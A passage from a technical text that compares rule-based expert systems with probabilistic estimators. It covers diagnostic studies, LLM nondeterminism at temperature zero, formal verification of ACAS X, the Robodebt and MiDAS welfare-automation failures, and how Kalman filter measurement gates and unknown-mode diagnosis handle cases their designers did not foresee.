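The rules went from evidence to action. A positive laboratory test counted as evidence of infection by *Phytophthora*, a fungus that attacks the roots, and a suspected infection led to a fungicide recommendation. The diagram's arrows went from cause to effect, so the expert had to say how often infected trees test positive. The diagram also included the cost of treatment, the value of a healthy tree, and a catch-all for other root disorders.

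Henrion and colleagues report that the diagram was somewhat larger than the rule-based version and took somewhat more effort to build, but it covered more cases and could answer more kinds of question. In one case, the calculation showed that fungicide was barely worth its price, which went against the expert's intuition. He changed his mind after going through the reasoning with the analyst. The rule-based version would have reproduced his original intuition, because its developers had tuned it to agree with him.

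This comparison involved only one problem and one expert, and a different pair of developers might have found the opposite. Ontario Hydro, a Canadian power utility, and the research institute SRI International had a similar experience on a larger scale. They began building a program to diagnose generator faults using rules and certainty factors, ran into difficulties, and converted it to a network of about 1,000 variables. The developers had never used probabilities but found the network a far more natural way to write down what the experts knew about causes.

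### Fifty minutes or thirty-two

For each of five engine symptoms, Kalagnanam and Henrion asked the two cooperative mechanics in what order they would test the possible faulty parts to find the fault as quickly as possible. They also asked how long each test took and how likely each part was to be faulty. From these estimates they calculated the best order, assuming that exactly one part is faulty and that each test is conclusive, and compared it with the order each mechanic had given.

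The best order runs the tests from the lowest to the highest ratio of the time a test takes to the probability that it finds the fault. For any two consecutive tests, keeping their order saves the time of the second whenever the first finds the fault, and swapping them saves the time of the first whenever the second finds it. The expected saving is larger when the test with the lower ratio goes first.

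One mechanic gave these figures for an engine that idles poorly because of its carburettor:

| Possible fault | Minutes to test | Probability | Minutes ÷ probability | Mechanic's order | Best order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle speed needs adjusting | 15 | 0.263 | 57 | 1 | 2 |
| Clogged speed jet | 30 | 0.105 | 286 | 2 | 3 |
| Air leak | 15 | 0.526 | 29 | 3 | 1 |
| Excess fuel from the pump | 30 | 0.105 | 286 | 4 | 4 |

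To find the expected time, multiply the length of each test by the probability that the mechanic still needs it:

- Mechanic's order: 15 + 30 × 0.737 + 15 × 0.632 + 30 × 0.105 ≈ 50 minutes
- Best order: 15 + 15 × 0.474 + 30 × 0.210 + 30 × 0.105 ≈ 32 minutes

The mechanic believed that an air leak was the cause more than half the time and that checking for one took only 15 minutes. Yet he put that check third, after a half-hour test for a much rarer cause.

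The calculated orders cut the expected time by an average of 14% across both mechanics and all five symptoms. Most of the reduction came from four of the ten comparisons. In three others the mechanic's order was as good as the calculated one, and in the remaining three the calculated order saved about 5% or less.

The calculated order was certain to score at least as well as the other, because it is the best possible order given the mechanic's own estimates, and the study used those same estimates to score both orders. The study timed no actual repairs, but it does show the size of the gap and gives some evidence that the gap is real, since the estimates could be wrong by a factor of up to about 2.5 before the advantage disappeared.

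The mechanics may also have had other aims. One accepted the new order of tests once he understood the calculation, but the other rejected it because he preferred to follow the path of causes through the engine. Kalagnanam and Henrion raised the possibility that mechanics had learned to take as long as a customer would tolerate. A written order of tests does not show these motives. If the program stores times and probabilities instead, anyone can see what it is minimising, and a garage that buys a faster testing device can change one number and recalculate the order.

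### Sixty people and an imaginary machine

In *Comparing Expert Systems Built Using Different Uncertain Inference Systems*, Vaughan, Perrin and colleagues (2013) describe a more controlled test they ran at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas, also around 1990. They objected that single-expert studies such as the apple-tree comparison could not separate the effect of the method from that of the skill and preferences of the people using it, so they trained 60 volunteers as experts on a fictitious machine.

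The volunteers saw temperature and pressure readings, guessed whether the machine was working and then learned the answer. They continued until about 85% of their guesses were correct, which was close to the best possible. The machine had a 10% chance of being faulty if both readings were normal, 20% if one was high and 90% if both were high. Each volunteer then built a diagnostic program using one of six randomly assigned methods and adjusted it until satisfied. Finally, each program diagnosed 30 new cases.

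Two of the methods, EMYCIN and PROSPECTOR, used weighted rules. EMYCIN is MYCIN's software without the medical knowledge, and PROSPECTOR comes from a program for mineral exploration. In the "simple probability" method, the volunteer stated how often the machine was faulty for each of the four combinations of readings. The table shows the share of correct diagnoses.

| Method | Readings agree | Readings conflict |
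|---|---|---|
| EMYCIN (weighted rules) | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| PROSPECTOR (weighted rules) | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| Simple probability | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Linear regression | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Fuzzy sets | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Dempster–Shafer belief functions | 0.93 | 0.60 |

When the readings conflicted, the machine was working 80% of the time, so a program that always answered "working" would have scored about 0.80. Tossing a coin would have scored 0.50. The programs with weighted rules did worse than the coin because they kept reporting faults that weren't there.

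The EMYCIN programs misdiagnosed cases with conflicting readings because EMYCIN users gave too much weight to the evidence for a fault. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated that evidence at 0.81 when only the pressure was high and 0.59 when only the temperature was. The simple-probability group gave 0.43 and 0.40. These were also too high, at about twice the true figure of 0.20, but they were below one half, so the program still reached the right diagnosis. The EMYCIN users had judged these cases better themselves during training, when they were no more likely than anyone else to guess "faulty". Missing rules do not explain the errors, since programs with explicit rules for conflicting readings were generally less accurate than those that relied on default values.

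Vaughan and colleagues suggest that the rule writers could not foresee how their weights would combine. A weight that worked when both readings were high was too strong when only one was. The simple-probability group did not have this problem, because each of their numbers had a plain meaning and affected only one combination of readings.

The study does not show that written rules are worse in general, because a single unweighted rule, "if both readings are high, report a fault", would have matched the best possible score. The volunteers went wrong when they tried to express uncertainty through weighted rules. Even so, at least one of them built a very accurate program with each method.

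The winning method also scales badly, because it needs a number for every combination of readings, as the full liver table did. Noisy-OR, the usual shortcut, fails on this machine. If it is set to give 10% with no high reading and 20% with one, it gives only 29% with two, while the true figure is 90%. Two high readings together raise the probability much more than their separate effects would suggest, and noisy-OR assumes that readings don't interact in this way. A designer can give those two variables a full table and use noisy-OR elsewhere, but only if someone has already found the interaction.

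The number of values people must set seems to matter as much as the form those values take. Volunteers who used PROSPECTOR set 13 numbers on average, while those who used linear regression set three. The PROSPECTOR users needed more than twice as many rounds of adjustment, but the difference in effort disappeared once Vaughan and colleagues allowed for how many numbers each method required.

### What data and language models change

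Records can replace some of an expert's answers. HEPAR-BN, the full network behind the liver example, took about 50 hours of experts' time, compared with about 150 for a rule-based program in the same field. But the 50 hours covered only the diagram, and an algorithm learned all the numbers from patient records. A Warsaw clinic had kept those records since 1990, with more than 200 findings for each case. Physicians had already done much of the expert work there, because they had to diagnose every patient before the algorithm could learn anything.

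The numbers also did not transfer well between hospitals. Onísko and colleagues tested the network on 166 patients in Rotterdam who did not have primary biliary cirrhosis, a disease of the bile ducts. The network wrongly reported the disease in one of them when it used numbers learned from other Rotterdam patients, and in 57 when it used numbers learned in Warsaw. The disease was present in 40% of the Warsaw cases and only 8% of the Rotterdam ones, which probably explains part of the difference. A new starting probability might have removed many of the false alarms, but someone would first have had to compare the network's answers with the correct diagnoses.

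In the 1980s, Gruber tried to combine the advantages of both methods. His program recorded how an expert worked through a case, then prompted the expert for the reasons behind each decision. In one experiment, a heart surgeon answered its questions about treating a patient. Most machine learning today uses examples without the reasons, which makes the examples easier to collect but the resulting model harder to question.

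Large language models have sped up another part of the work. They are trained on textbooks, manuals and journal articles, which knowledge engineers also used, and can draft a rule, a network diagram or a list of probabilities in seconds. In MYCIN's loop, this helps with proposing a change and writing it into the program. Someone still has to rerun the old cases, work out with an expert why one of them now fails, and try new ones, because a plausible draft can be wrong. The volunteers at McDonnell Douglas knew their machine well, but many of them still wrote weights that gave the wrong answer whenever the readings conflicted.

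Some knowledge is also missing from the texts. One mechanic could not put his tests into words. The most common carburettor fault also depends on whose motorcycles a garage repairs. A language model can give a typical figure for how common a fault is in motorcycles generally, but the garage would have to correct it from its own repair records.

Language models may save the most on upkeep. A model that read each of Digital's product announcements could have proposed many of the roughly 3,000 rule changes that XCON needed every year. Checking those changes would still have required past orders with configurations known to be right, and people would have had to keep replacing those orders as the products changed.

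## Whether determinism makes a system predictable

MYCIN's developers checked each change by rerunning cases overnight, and this check relied on determinism. If an unchanged program could have answered the same case differently on two nights, they could not have told which differences came from the edit.

Determinism, predictability, verifiability and correctness are separate properties, so a deterministic program may lack any of the other three. A system is predictable if a person who knows it can say in advance how it will act. It is verifiable if someone can prove, under stated assumptions, that it always meets a written requirement. It is correct if its answers are right.

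The table of costs in ACAS X is deterministic, since the same belief state and previous command always lead to the same choice. Even so, some of its advice surprised experienced engineers. Most people can predict that a good chatbot will name Paris as the capital of France, but nobody can prove that it will do so for every wording of the question. An auditor can prove that a program divides annual income by 26 exactly as its specification requires, even if the result is the wrong income for a particular fortnight.

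### Repeatable probabilities and random rules

A probabilistic system can be deterministic, because calculating probabilities doesn't require randomness. The Kalman filter that put an aircraft at 101.5 m would do so every time it received the same prediction and reading. The pump estimator would likewise always calculate a probability of 77% from two high readings.

Some estimators, such as the particle filter, use random draws. A particle filter represents its belief state as a set of samples, each a guess at the true state. It moves every sample forward with some random variation, then favours those that fit the new reading. Engineers use it when exact arithmetic would be too difficult. Suppose the true probability of a pump fault is 15% and the filter draws 100 independent samples. In about 7% of runs, more than 20 samples will represent a faulty pump, enough for the program to stop a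 pump that exact arithmetic would have left running. With 1,000 samples this almost never happens. An engineer can also fix the seed, the number that starts the random sequence, which makes every run identical.

Rule-based systems can be random too, as with the random strategy in CLIPS.

### A billion combinations

The pump's two sensors produced four situations, few enough for anyone to check. Thirty yes-or-no conditions produce 2³⁰ situations, or about 1.07 billion. A person who checked one every second without a break would need 34 years. A computer could run through them quickly, but somebody would still have to know the right answer for each.

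The order in which rules run can also make a deterministic system hard to predict. Suppose a benefit starts at $400 and two rules apply to a claimant. One cuts the payment by 10% and the other adds $50 for a child. The claimant receives $410 if the cut comes first and $405 if the child supplement does. Both versions of the program are deterministic and contain the same rules. An engineer who reads each rule separately will not see the difference, and ten rules can run in more than 3.6 million orders.

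Real programs are usually more manageable than these figures suggest, because most rules test only a few conditions and many orders give the same result. The ONCOCIN checker took advantage of this by examining small groups of related rules. A person can also trace a surprising answer back through the rules that produced it, as physicians could with MYCIN, but only after the program has given the answer.

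### Language models at temperature zero

A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects a language model's choice of the next token, which is a word or part of one. At zero, the program always takes the most probable token, so the same question should get the same answer.

In practice, determinism often doesn't make a system predictable. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, describes a test in which a large Qwen model was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

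The differences begin with rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the last ones. When two tokens are almost equally probable, that can change which one ranks higher, and every later token is then computed from a different text.

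Thinking Machines Lab traced the variation in a model's output to batching. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together, and its software splits up the sums differently depending on how many requests there are. That number depends on how busy the server is. Many engineers had blamed parallel hardware, on the theory that the order of addition depends on which processor core finishes first, but the lab found that the calculations a model normally uses to produce text avoid this problem.

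The server is deterministic only if its input is taken to be everyone's requests rather than a single user's question. That user can't know who else is sending requests at that moment.

The researchers fixed this by making the software add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the fix increased the time for 1,000 requests by about 62%, from 26 seconds to 42. The developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, later reduced the overhead to about 34%, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026).

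Making one user's answers repeatable can also slow down service for others. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, measured a server handling 11 requests at 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use a slower method and the speed fell to 415 tokens per second. Their alternative generates tokens at full speed, recomputes them in groups of a fixed size and discards any that differ. More than half the requests needed no correction.

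Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, instead handled each prompt separately and then padded every batch to the same size, which made the server 15% to 324% faster than the original kind of fix. Their guarantee does not cover different hardware, software versions or number formats, so an upgrade may change the answers. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found that an answer could also change when the server reused stored calculations for text it had already processed, even when requests ran one at a time.

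Repeatable answers help engineers find faults and let an auditor reproduce a disputed decision. But repeatability does not make the model predictable, because changing one word of the prompt may still produce a very different answer.

### What a proof about ACAS X covers

The table in ACAS X was far too large to verify entry by entry, so Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues began with the physics of flight in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. For each command, they worked out a safe region, meaning the positions and speeds from which a pilot who obeys the command will avoid a near-collision.

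Suppose two aircraft are flying level towards each other at the same altitude, and one pilot receives a command to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. If the pilot reacts at once and accelerates upwards at a quarter of the force of gravity, the aircraft gains the 100 feet it needs in about 5.6 seconds. The command is safe if the other aircraft will take longer than that to come within 500 feet horizontally.

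If the pilot takes three seconds to react, the required time rises to about 17 seconds. The increase is so large because the model allows for the worst case, in which the pilot accelerates downwards at up to a third of the force of gravity during the delay and then has to reverse the descent.

The researchers used KeYmaera, a program for verifying systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions, to prove that no near-collision can occur in their model as long as every command meets its safety condition. The theorem does not depend on the table, so engineers can check each new version of the table against the same formulas.

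*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015) reports this comparison at about 649 billion points. With a three-second delay, 2.3% of them, about 15 billion, were counterexamples, meaning that the table's choice was not provably safe but another command would have been. The remaining 97.7% included points where no available command could guarantee safety, so not all of them were proved safe.

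In one counterexample, an aircraft was climbing at 3,000 feet per minute while another, 1,200 feet above it, was descending at the same rate. If both had carried on, they would have passed each other's altitude safely. Instead, the climbing pilot obeyed the table's command, "Do not climb", and levelled off into the other aircraft's path. The two nearly collided about 20 seconds later. The researchers traced the problem mainly to inaccurate estimates of horizontal timing, and the developers began to improve that part of the system.

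Other counterexamples may have been harmless. In the model, a pilot keeps following the first command, but ACAS X can issue a new one every second. In many of these cases, a later command would have corrected the first.

The proof also has gaps in the other direction. It assumes that:

- ACAS X knows the positions and speeds of both aircraft exactly.
- Neither aircraft turns, and the other one keeps a constant vertical speed and has no collision avoidance system of its own.
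- The pilot obeys within the assumed time and with at least the assumed acceleration.

The first assumption leaves out the sensor uncertainty that ACAS X was designed to handle. The comparison also covered only the points stored in the table and excluded the adjustments that ACAS X makes in flight, such as those for nearby ground. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between the stored points, and a command can be the best choice there without being the best at any of the surrounding points.

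Despite these limits, Jeannin and colleagues found a design fault that earlier development had not removed. They also proposed using the safe regions inside ACAS X, for example to replace a command that failed the check. This would make ACAS X more of a hybrid, with a proved rule checking the optimised table's commands.

### Robodebt

The Australian government's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and used a much simpler calculation. Its purpose was to find people who had earned more than they reported while receiving benefits. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how it worked:

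1. The program took a person's annual income from tax records.
2. It spread that income evenly over the fortnights of the year.
3. It compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.
4. If the average was higher, the agency invited the person to show that they had not under-reported.
5. If they could not, it demanded repayment.

Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Their annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the program would record A$1,000 of undeclared income for every fortnight on benefits. The person might have to disprove this years later, since the search for debts went back as far as 2010–11.

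The scheme affected more than 440,000 people, according to The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme*, although the Australian government has also put the number of victims at more than 500,000. In 2023, a Royal Commission found that the averaging did not follow the legally required method of calculating income and often produced wrong results. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

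Anyone could have worked out by hand what the rule would do to a person with irregular earnings. Before Cabinet ministers approved the scheme in March 2015, the Department of Social Services had advised that the proposed averaging was unlawful, but the proposal put to ministers mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. By the end of 2016, people were publicly criticising the scheme's accuracy. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated and concluded in April 2017 that the scheme complied with the law. In September 2019 the government's Solicitor-General advised that it was unlawful, and the scheme ended shortly afterwards.

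The National Anti-Corruption Commission examined six people and found serious corrupt conduct by two officials. One had intentionally misled another department while the proposal was being prepared, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. A readable rule gave little protection when officials withheld information from the people who were supposed to check it.

### MiDAS

Michigan had made a similar mistake with unemployment benefits. From October 2013 to August 2015, its $47 million computer system, MiDAS, identified fraud and set penalties in roughly 50,000 cases involving about 40,000 people. The state had designed it to run without human intervention, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016). The state later re-examined some of the fraud findings, and 93% of those were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

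A later review covered about 28,000 cases in which staff had some involvement. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency reversed 6,872 of the first 14,454 cases, or 47.5%. The lower rate may mean that staff caught some of the errors, but the two groups of cases could also have differed in other ways.

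In 72% of these reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. Someone who earned $7,800 in six weeks and was then laid off would appear to have worked all 13 weeks at $600 a week, seven of them undeclared. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.

Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records that point to another fault besides averaging, a major problem with importing data that often led MiDAS to accuse people without all the information it needed. Even a correct rule can give the same wrong answer every time if the same facts are missing.

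### Are repeated errors easier to repair?

Defenders of fixed rules can reply that consistent errors are at least easier to trace and correct. If a thousand caseworkers had each misjudged incomes in their own way, investigators would have had to reopen every file to find the mistakes. The Robodebt debts shared one faulty step, averaging, so the government could cancel every demand that relied on it without deciding who might have owed money. The Michigan reviewers could likewise attribute most of their reversals to a single practice.

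This advantage did not make redress quick or cheap. The Australian government cancelled or refunded A$1.76 billion in debts. A court approved a further A$475 million in compensation only on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, nearly seven years after the Solicitor-General's advice. In Michigan, the agency needed weekly wage figures to uphold a finding based on averaging, and often struggled to get them from employers.

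Repetition is also why the harm was so large. A caseworker who misunderstands irregular pay affects the people on their own list, but a central program repeats the same error for everyone. A learned model used for every claim could do this too.

Tracing an error does not strictly require determinism either. Investigators need to know which version of the program made a decision, what data it had and why it reached that result. They can replay a particle filter exactly, despite its use of random numbers, if it recorded its random seed. Determinism alone does not make replay possible, because investigators also need the program's inputs.

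### Where the law draws the line

The European Union's AI Act defines AI by whether a system infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions, not by whether the system is deterministic. Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes systems based on rules defined entirely by people for carrying out operations automatically.

A fixed averaging formula like Robodebt's would therefore probably fall outside the Act. The Act does cover some rule-based programs, because reasoning from encoded knowledge counts as inference under the same recital. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 give early expert systems for medical diagnosis as an example, which suggests that a program like MYCIN would qualify. A Kalman filter is hard to classify because it estimates unobserved quantities but does so with a fixed formula.

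The definition has applied since 2 February 2025. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most duties on high-risk systems, but the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them. Programs outside the definition can still fall under the EU's data protection law, which restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data, whatever technique the program uses.

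Australia's response to Robodebt focuses on automation itself. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government services, with a clear route to review and with business rules and algorithms open to independent experts. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the government has asked the Attorney-General to lead work on such a framework. A newer tool for classifying aged-care needs has drawn 834 requests for internal review. Human assessors collect the tool's data but cannot override its result. The Senate has passed a bill that would let them, but the lower house had not approved it at the time of the iTnews report.

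## What each kind of system does with a case its designers did not foresee

Robodebt's averaging formula suited people with steady earnings, but it also produced a figure for everyone else. If the program had stopped and reported that it could not handle irregular earnings, it would have done far less harm. Rule-based systems and estimators can both produce answers in cases they cannot handle, though for different reasons, and designers have tried several ways to make them stop instead.

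### No match, a default or the wrong match

MYCIN's developers finished the program before researchers understood Legionnaires' disease, so it had no rules about the bacterium responsible. *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) reports that MYCIN replied "unrecognized response" when given the name of a new bacterium. This failure is fairly safe with a physician at the keyboard, because the physician learns at once to look elsewhere. Nobody was watching the pump, and it kept running because no rule matched.

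If a physician reported the cholera bacterium in a patient's intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and gave no warning. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died long before then. MYCIN could represent bacteria, symptoms, tests and drugs, but not illness or death, so it could not account for the danger. McCarthy called such programs "brittle" because they are hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually do not detect when a case falls outside it.

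A default decides unforeseen cases in advance, but it can make a rule match wrongly. Physicians tend to record the signs they find and few of the signs they don't, so a diagnostic program needs a policy for blanks. Onísko and colleagues describe the policy in HEPAR-RB, a Dutch rule-based program for liver disease. The program treats jaundice as absent if the physician examined the patient for signs and did not record it, and as unknown if there was no examination. This is sensible, but if the physician saw jaundice and forgot to record it, any rule that requires its absence can match.

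A rule that was correct when written can also start to match wrongly years later. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, collected nine faults in hospital software. One organisation had a rule that reminded clinicians to treat smokers who were not yet taking a drug to help them quit. The rule checked a list of ingredients that included varenicline, an oral drug for quitting smoking. In 2021 US regulators approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes. The software automatically added the spray to the list, and the reminder stopped appearing for smokers who used it, although nobody had edited the rule.

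Another alert had the opposite fault. Patients who take cyclosporine to prevent the rejection of a transplanted organ need regular checks of their drug levels, but the alert also recommended these checks for patients who use cyclosporine eye drops, who do not need them.

Clinicians' complaints about unnecessary alerts exposed three of the nine faults. When an alert fails to appear, clinicians see nothing to complain about. One of the researchers discovered the varenicline fault only after seeing a Facebook advertisement for the spray.

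Wright and colleagues advise developers to specify how a patient takes a drug, even if there is currently only one way to take it, but they have to do this drug by drug. One organisation had set its software to ignore duplicate prescriptions if the patient took the two drugs in different ways. That rule works for a shampoo and a tablet, but it also suppressed the warning for patients receiving one blood thinner by mouth and another by injection.

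### Certainty about the least bad explanation

An estimator's probabilities must add up to one, so any probability one hypothesis loses goes to the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* describes the idea that evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors as central to Bayesian reasoning, and compares it to Sherlock Holmes's remark that whatever remains after eliminating the impossible must be the truth. The method works only if the true hypothesis is among those considered.

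Suppose that the pump program knows of two faults, a worn bearing and a blocked valve, and considers them equally likely. It then observes a pattern of vibration that a worn bearing would produce one time in a million and a blocked valve one time in a billion. Bayes' rule gives

P(bearing | pattern) = 0.5 × 10⁻⁶ ÷ (0.5 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.5 × 10⁻⁹) ≈ 99.9%

Both explanations fit the evidence very poorly, but one fits it a thousand times better than the other, and the final probability reflects only that ratio. That probability is right if one of the two faults must be present. ACAS X likewise could not allow for aircraft landing side by side on parallel runways, because its model left out such landings.

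The calculation does contain a warning sign. The denominator, which is the probability the model gave this pattern before it was observed, is about one in two million. However, a program that raised an alarm whenever this figure was very low would often raise false alarms, because detailed observations are often improbable even when nothing is wrong. Any particular sequence of 20 coin tosses, for example, has a probability of about one in a million. The program can detect whether a low figure matters only by comparing it with an alternative.

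The designer can add a third hypothesis, "something else", as the apple-tree adviser did for other root disorders. Suppose this hypothesis starts at 1%, which leaves 49.5% for each of the named faults. Suppose also that it would produce the observed pattern one time in a thousand. Multiplying 0.01 by 0.001 gives 10 in a million, against about 0.5 in a million for the worn bearing. Observing the pattern therefore raises the probability of "something else" from 1% to about 95%.

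This result depends heavily on the one in a thousand:

| Chance of the pattern under "something else" | Resulting probability of "something else" |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 67% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2% |

An engineer can estimate the corresponding figure for a worn bearing by running pumps with worn bearings. But "something else" covers a loose bolt, a failed sensor and everything that nobody has thought of, which would all produce different vibrations. The starting 1% is easier to set, because the engineer can count how many past faults were not on the list. Those past faults are little help, though, in predicting what the next unforeseen fault will look like.

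One possible solution is to treat every possible pattern as equally likely under "something else", but the designer then has to decide how many patterns are possible. If the designer chooses 1,000, each pattern gets a probability of one in a thousand and the program diagnoses an unknown fault, whereas if the designer chooses 100,000, it diagnoses a bearing fault.

In *Diagnosis with Behavioral Modes* (1989), de Kleer and Williams made this idea work well for electronic circuits with a program called Sherlock. Earlier diagnostic programs that met an unforeseen fault either suggested useless measurements or stopped without a diagnosis. Sherlock gives every component an "unknown mode", which makes no predictions and so can never conflict with a measurement.

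One example circuit has three inverters in a row. Each inverter turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0, so the whole circuit should do the same. Sherlock's model of an inverter includes two specific faults, an output stuck at 0 and an output stuck at 1, and an unknown mode for any other fault. Suppose a technician finds that both inputs come out unchanged. A stuck inverter cannot explain this, because it would make the final output the same for both inputs. At least one inverter must therefore be in its unknown mode, and the program can suggest where to measure next to find it.

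The likelihood hardly matters in this case because the measurements rule out every named fault. If named faults remain possible, the program needs a number for the likelihood, and de Kleer and Williams treated all possible values of a measurement as equally likely. A measurement in a digital circuit has only two possible values, so the likelihood is one half. They described even this assumption as "sometimes invalid". A noisy vibration sensor rarely rules anything out completely and can report far more than two values, so a pump's designer would depend much more on the assumed likelihood. *Hybrid Diagnosis with Unknown Behavioral Modes* (Hofbaur and Williams, 2002) later extended the unknown mode to machines that combine discrete modes with continuous behaviour.

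Rule-based systems that rank a fixed list of options can also be forced to choose one when none of them fits. The driving planner PDM-Closed scored 15 paths at each step, and at an accident site none of them led around the obstacle.

### Measurement gates

Tracking and navigation software often has a simpler safeguard that needs no "something else". A measurement gate discards any reading that lies too far from the filter's prediction, and the filter's own stated uncertainty determines how far is too far. For a single quantity, a reading passes if

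(z − ẑ)² ÷ (P + R) ≤ threshold

where z is the reading, ẑ is the prediction, P is the variance of the prediction and R is the variance of the sensor. If the model is right, a threshold of 6.63 lets through 99% of valid readings. For readings with two parts, such as a radar's distance and bearing, the figure is 9.21, according to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026). The same textbook explains that in dense traffic a gate can reduce the readings that might belong to one object from dozens to a handful.

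In the NASA handbook *Navigation Filter Best Practices*, Carpenter and D'Souza (2025) consider gates essential for most spacecraft. The navigation filters approximate curved relationships with straight lines, and a very large correction would take a filter outside the range where the approximation holds.

In the earlier Kalman filter example, the prediction was 100 m with a variance of 4, and the sensor had a variance of 12. The reading of 106 m gives 36 ÷ 16 = 2.25 and passes the test. Now suppose the aircraft has unexpectedly climbed to 115 m and the sensor reports this correctly. The test gives 225 ÷ 16 ≈ 14.1, so the filter discards the correct reading and keeps its estimate of 100 m.

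The fault is that the filter's error estimate was too small. The filter was off by 15 m, but its estimated typical error was 2 m. With a typical error of 10 m, which is a variance of 100, the same reading would have given 225 ÷ 112 ≈ 2.0, so it would have passed and moved the estimate to about 113 m.

The filter can be slow to recover. Suppose it adds 1 to its variance before each new reading. If the gap stays at 15 m, the filter rejects the next 17 correct readings and accepts the 18th. If the gap grows by a metre with each reading, the filter never accepts another one and continues on its wrong prediction, much as happened on the lunar lander Hakuto-R in 2023.

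Engineers can cause this overconfidence. They often tune a filter by checking how far past readings fell from its predictions. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) shows that using only the readings that passed the gate underestimates the variance of these differences, because the gate has removed the largest ones. By the paper's formula, the estimate for two-dimensional readings is about 5% too small with a 99% gate and about 16% too small with a 95% gate. A filter tuned to the smaller figure has a narrower gate and may reject more valid readings. The bias appears even when the model is perfect. In the paper's simulation, correcting for the missing readings kept the estimate of sensor noise close to its true value.

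Delay has a similar effect. If an object moves at 30 m/s, a reading that arrives half a second late is off by 15 m, however accurate the sensor was. *Kalman Filtering with Uncertain and Asynchronous Measurement Epochs* warns that a gate can reject such a reading, and that camera-based systems are especially prone to delay because images take time to process. If the gate accepts late readings, their errors can build up until the estimate is useless.

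Instead of discarding a reading, a system can give it less weight. *Monocular Navigation Relative to Unknown Spacecraft Using a Transformer-Aided Kalman Filter* (2026) describes a gate that raises the sensor's assumed variance in proportion to how badly a reading fails the test. With the threshold and numbers above, the sensor's variance would rise from 12 to about 25, and the estimate would move 2 m towards the reading, compared with 3.75 m without a gate. The design still uses a conventional gate for points that the camera follows from image to image, and the developers found its threshold by trial and error in simulations.

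Carpenter and D'Souza recommend letting operators override the gate for each type of measurement, so that they can force the filter to accept or ignore readings. If the filter has become overconfident but its estimate still looks sound, they suggest resetting only the variance. In either case, someone has to work out that the readings are right and the stated uncertainty is wrong, because the gate measures only the distance between reading and prediction, which doesn't show which of the two is wrong.

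### Two liver programs away from home

Onísko and colleagues tested a rule base, HEPAR-RB, and an estimator, the Warsaw network HEPAR-BN, on patients from a hospital that had not helped build either system. HEPAR-RB covers nearly 80 disorders and HEPAR-BN covers 11. The researchers used 699 patients from Warsaw and 181 from Rotterdam. Only two diseases appeared in both sets of records, and only primary biliary cirrhosis had enough cases to study.

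The rules often reached no conclusion. One rule, for instance, points to primary biliary cirrhosis in a woman over 40 with chronic bile duct obstruction, but only if she also has either fingers that react abnormally to cold or both burning eyes and a dry mouth. If her record mentions none of these signs, the rule cannot match.

The network, by contrast, always ranks some disease first, so it would never have left a patient undiagnosed. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers counted its top-ranked disease as a diagnosis only if that disease's probability exceeded 50%. They also estimated the network's numbers separately from each hospital's records. When they tested it on patients from the hospital that had supplied the records, they excluded each patient's own record from the data used to diagnose that patient.

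| Program | Patients | Disease found, if present | Disease wrongly reported, if absent | Patients left unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Warsaw | 62% | 4% | 59% |
| Network, Warsaw numbers | Warsaw | 94% | 15% | 25% |
| Network, Rotterdam numbers | Warsaw | 61% | 3% | 62% |
| Rules | Rotterdam | 73% | 1% | 13% |
| Network, Rotterdam numbers | Rotterdam | 80% | 1% | 55% |
| Network, Warsaw numbers | Rotterdam | 93% | 34% | 21% |

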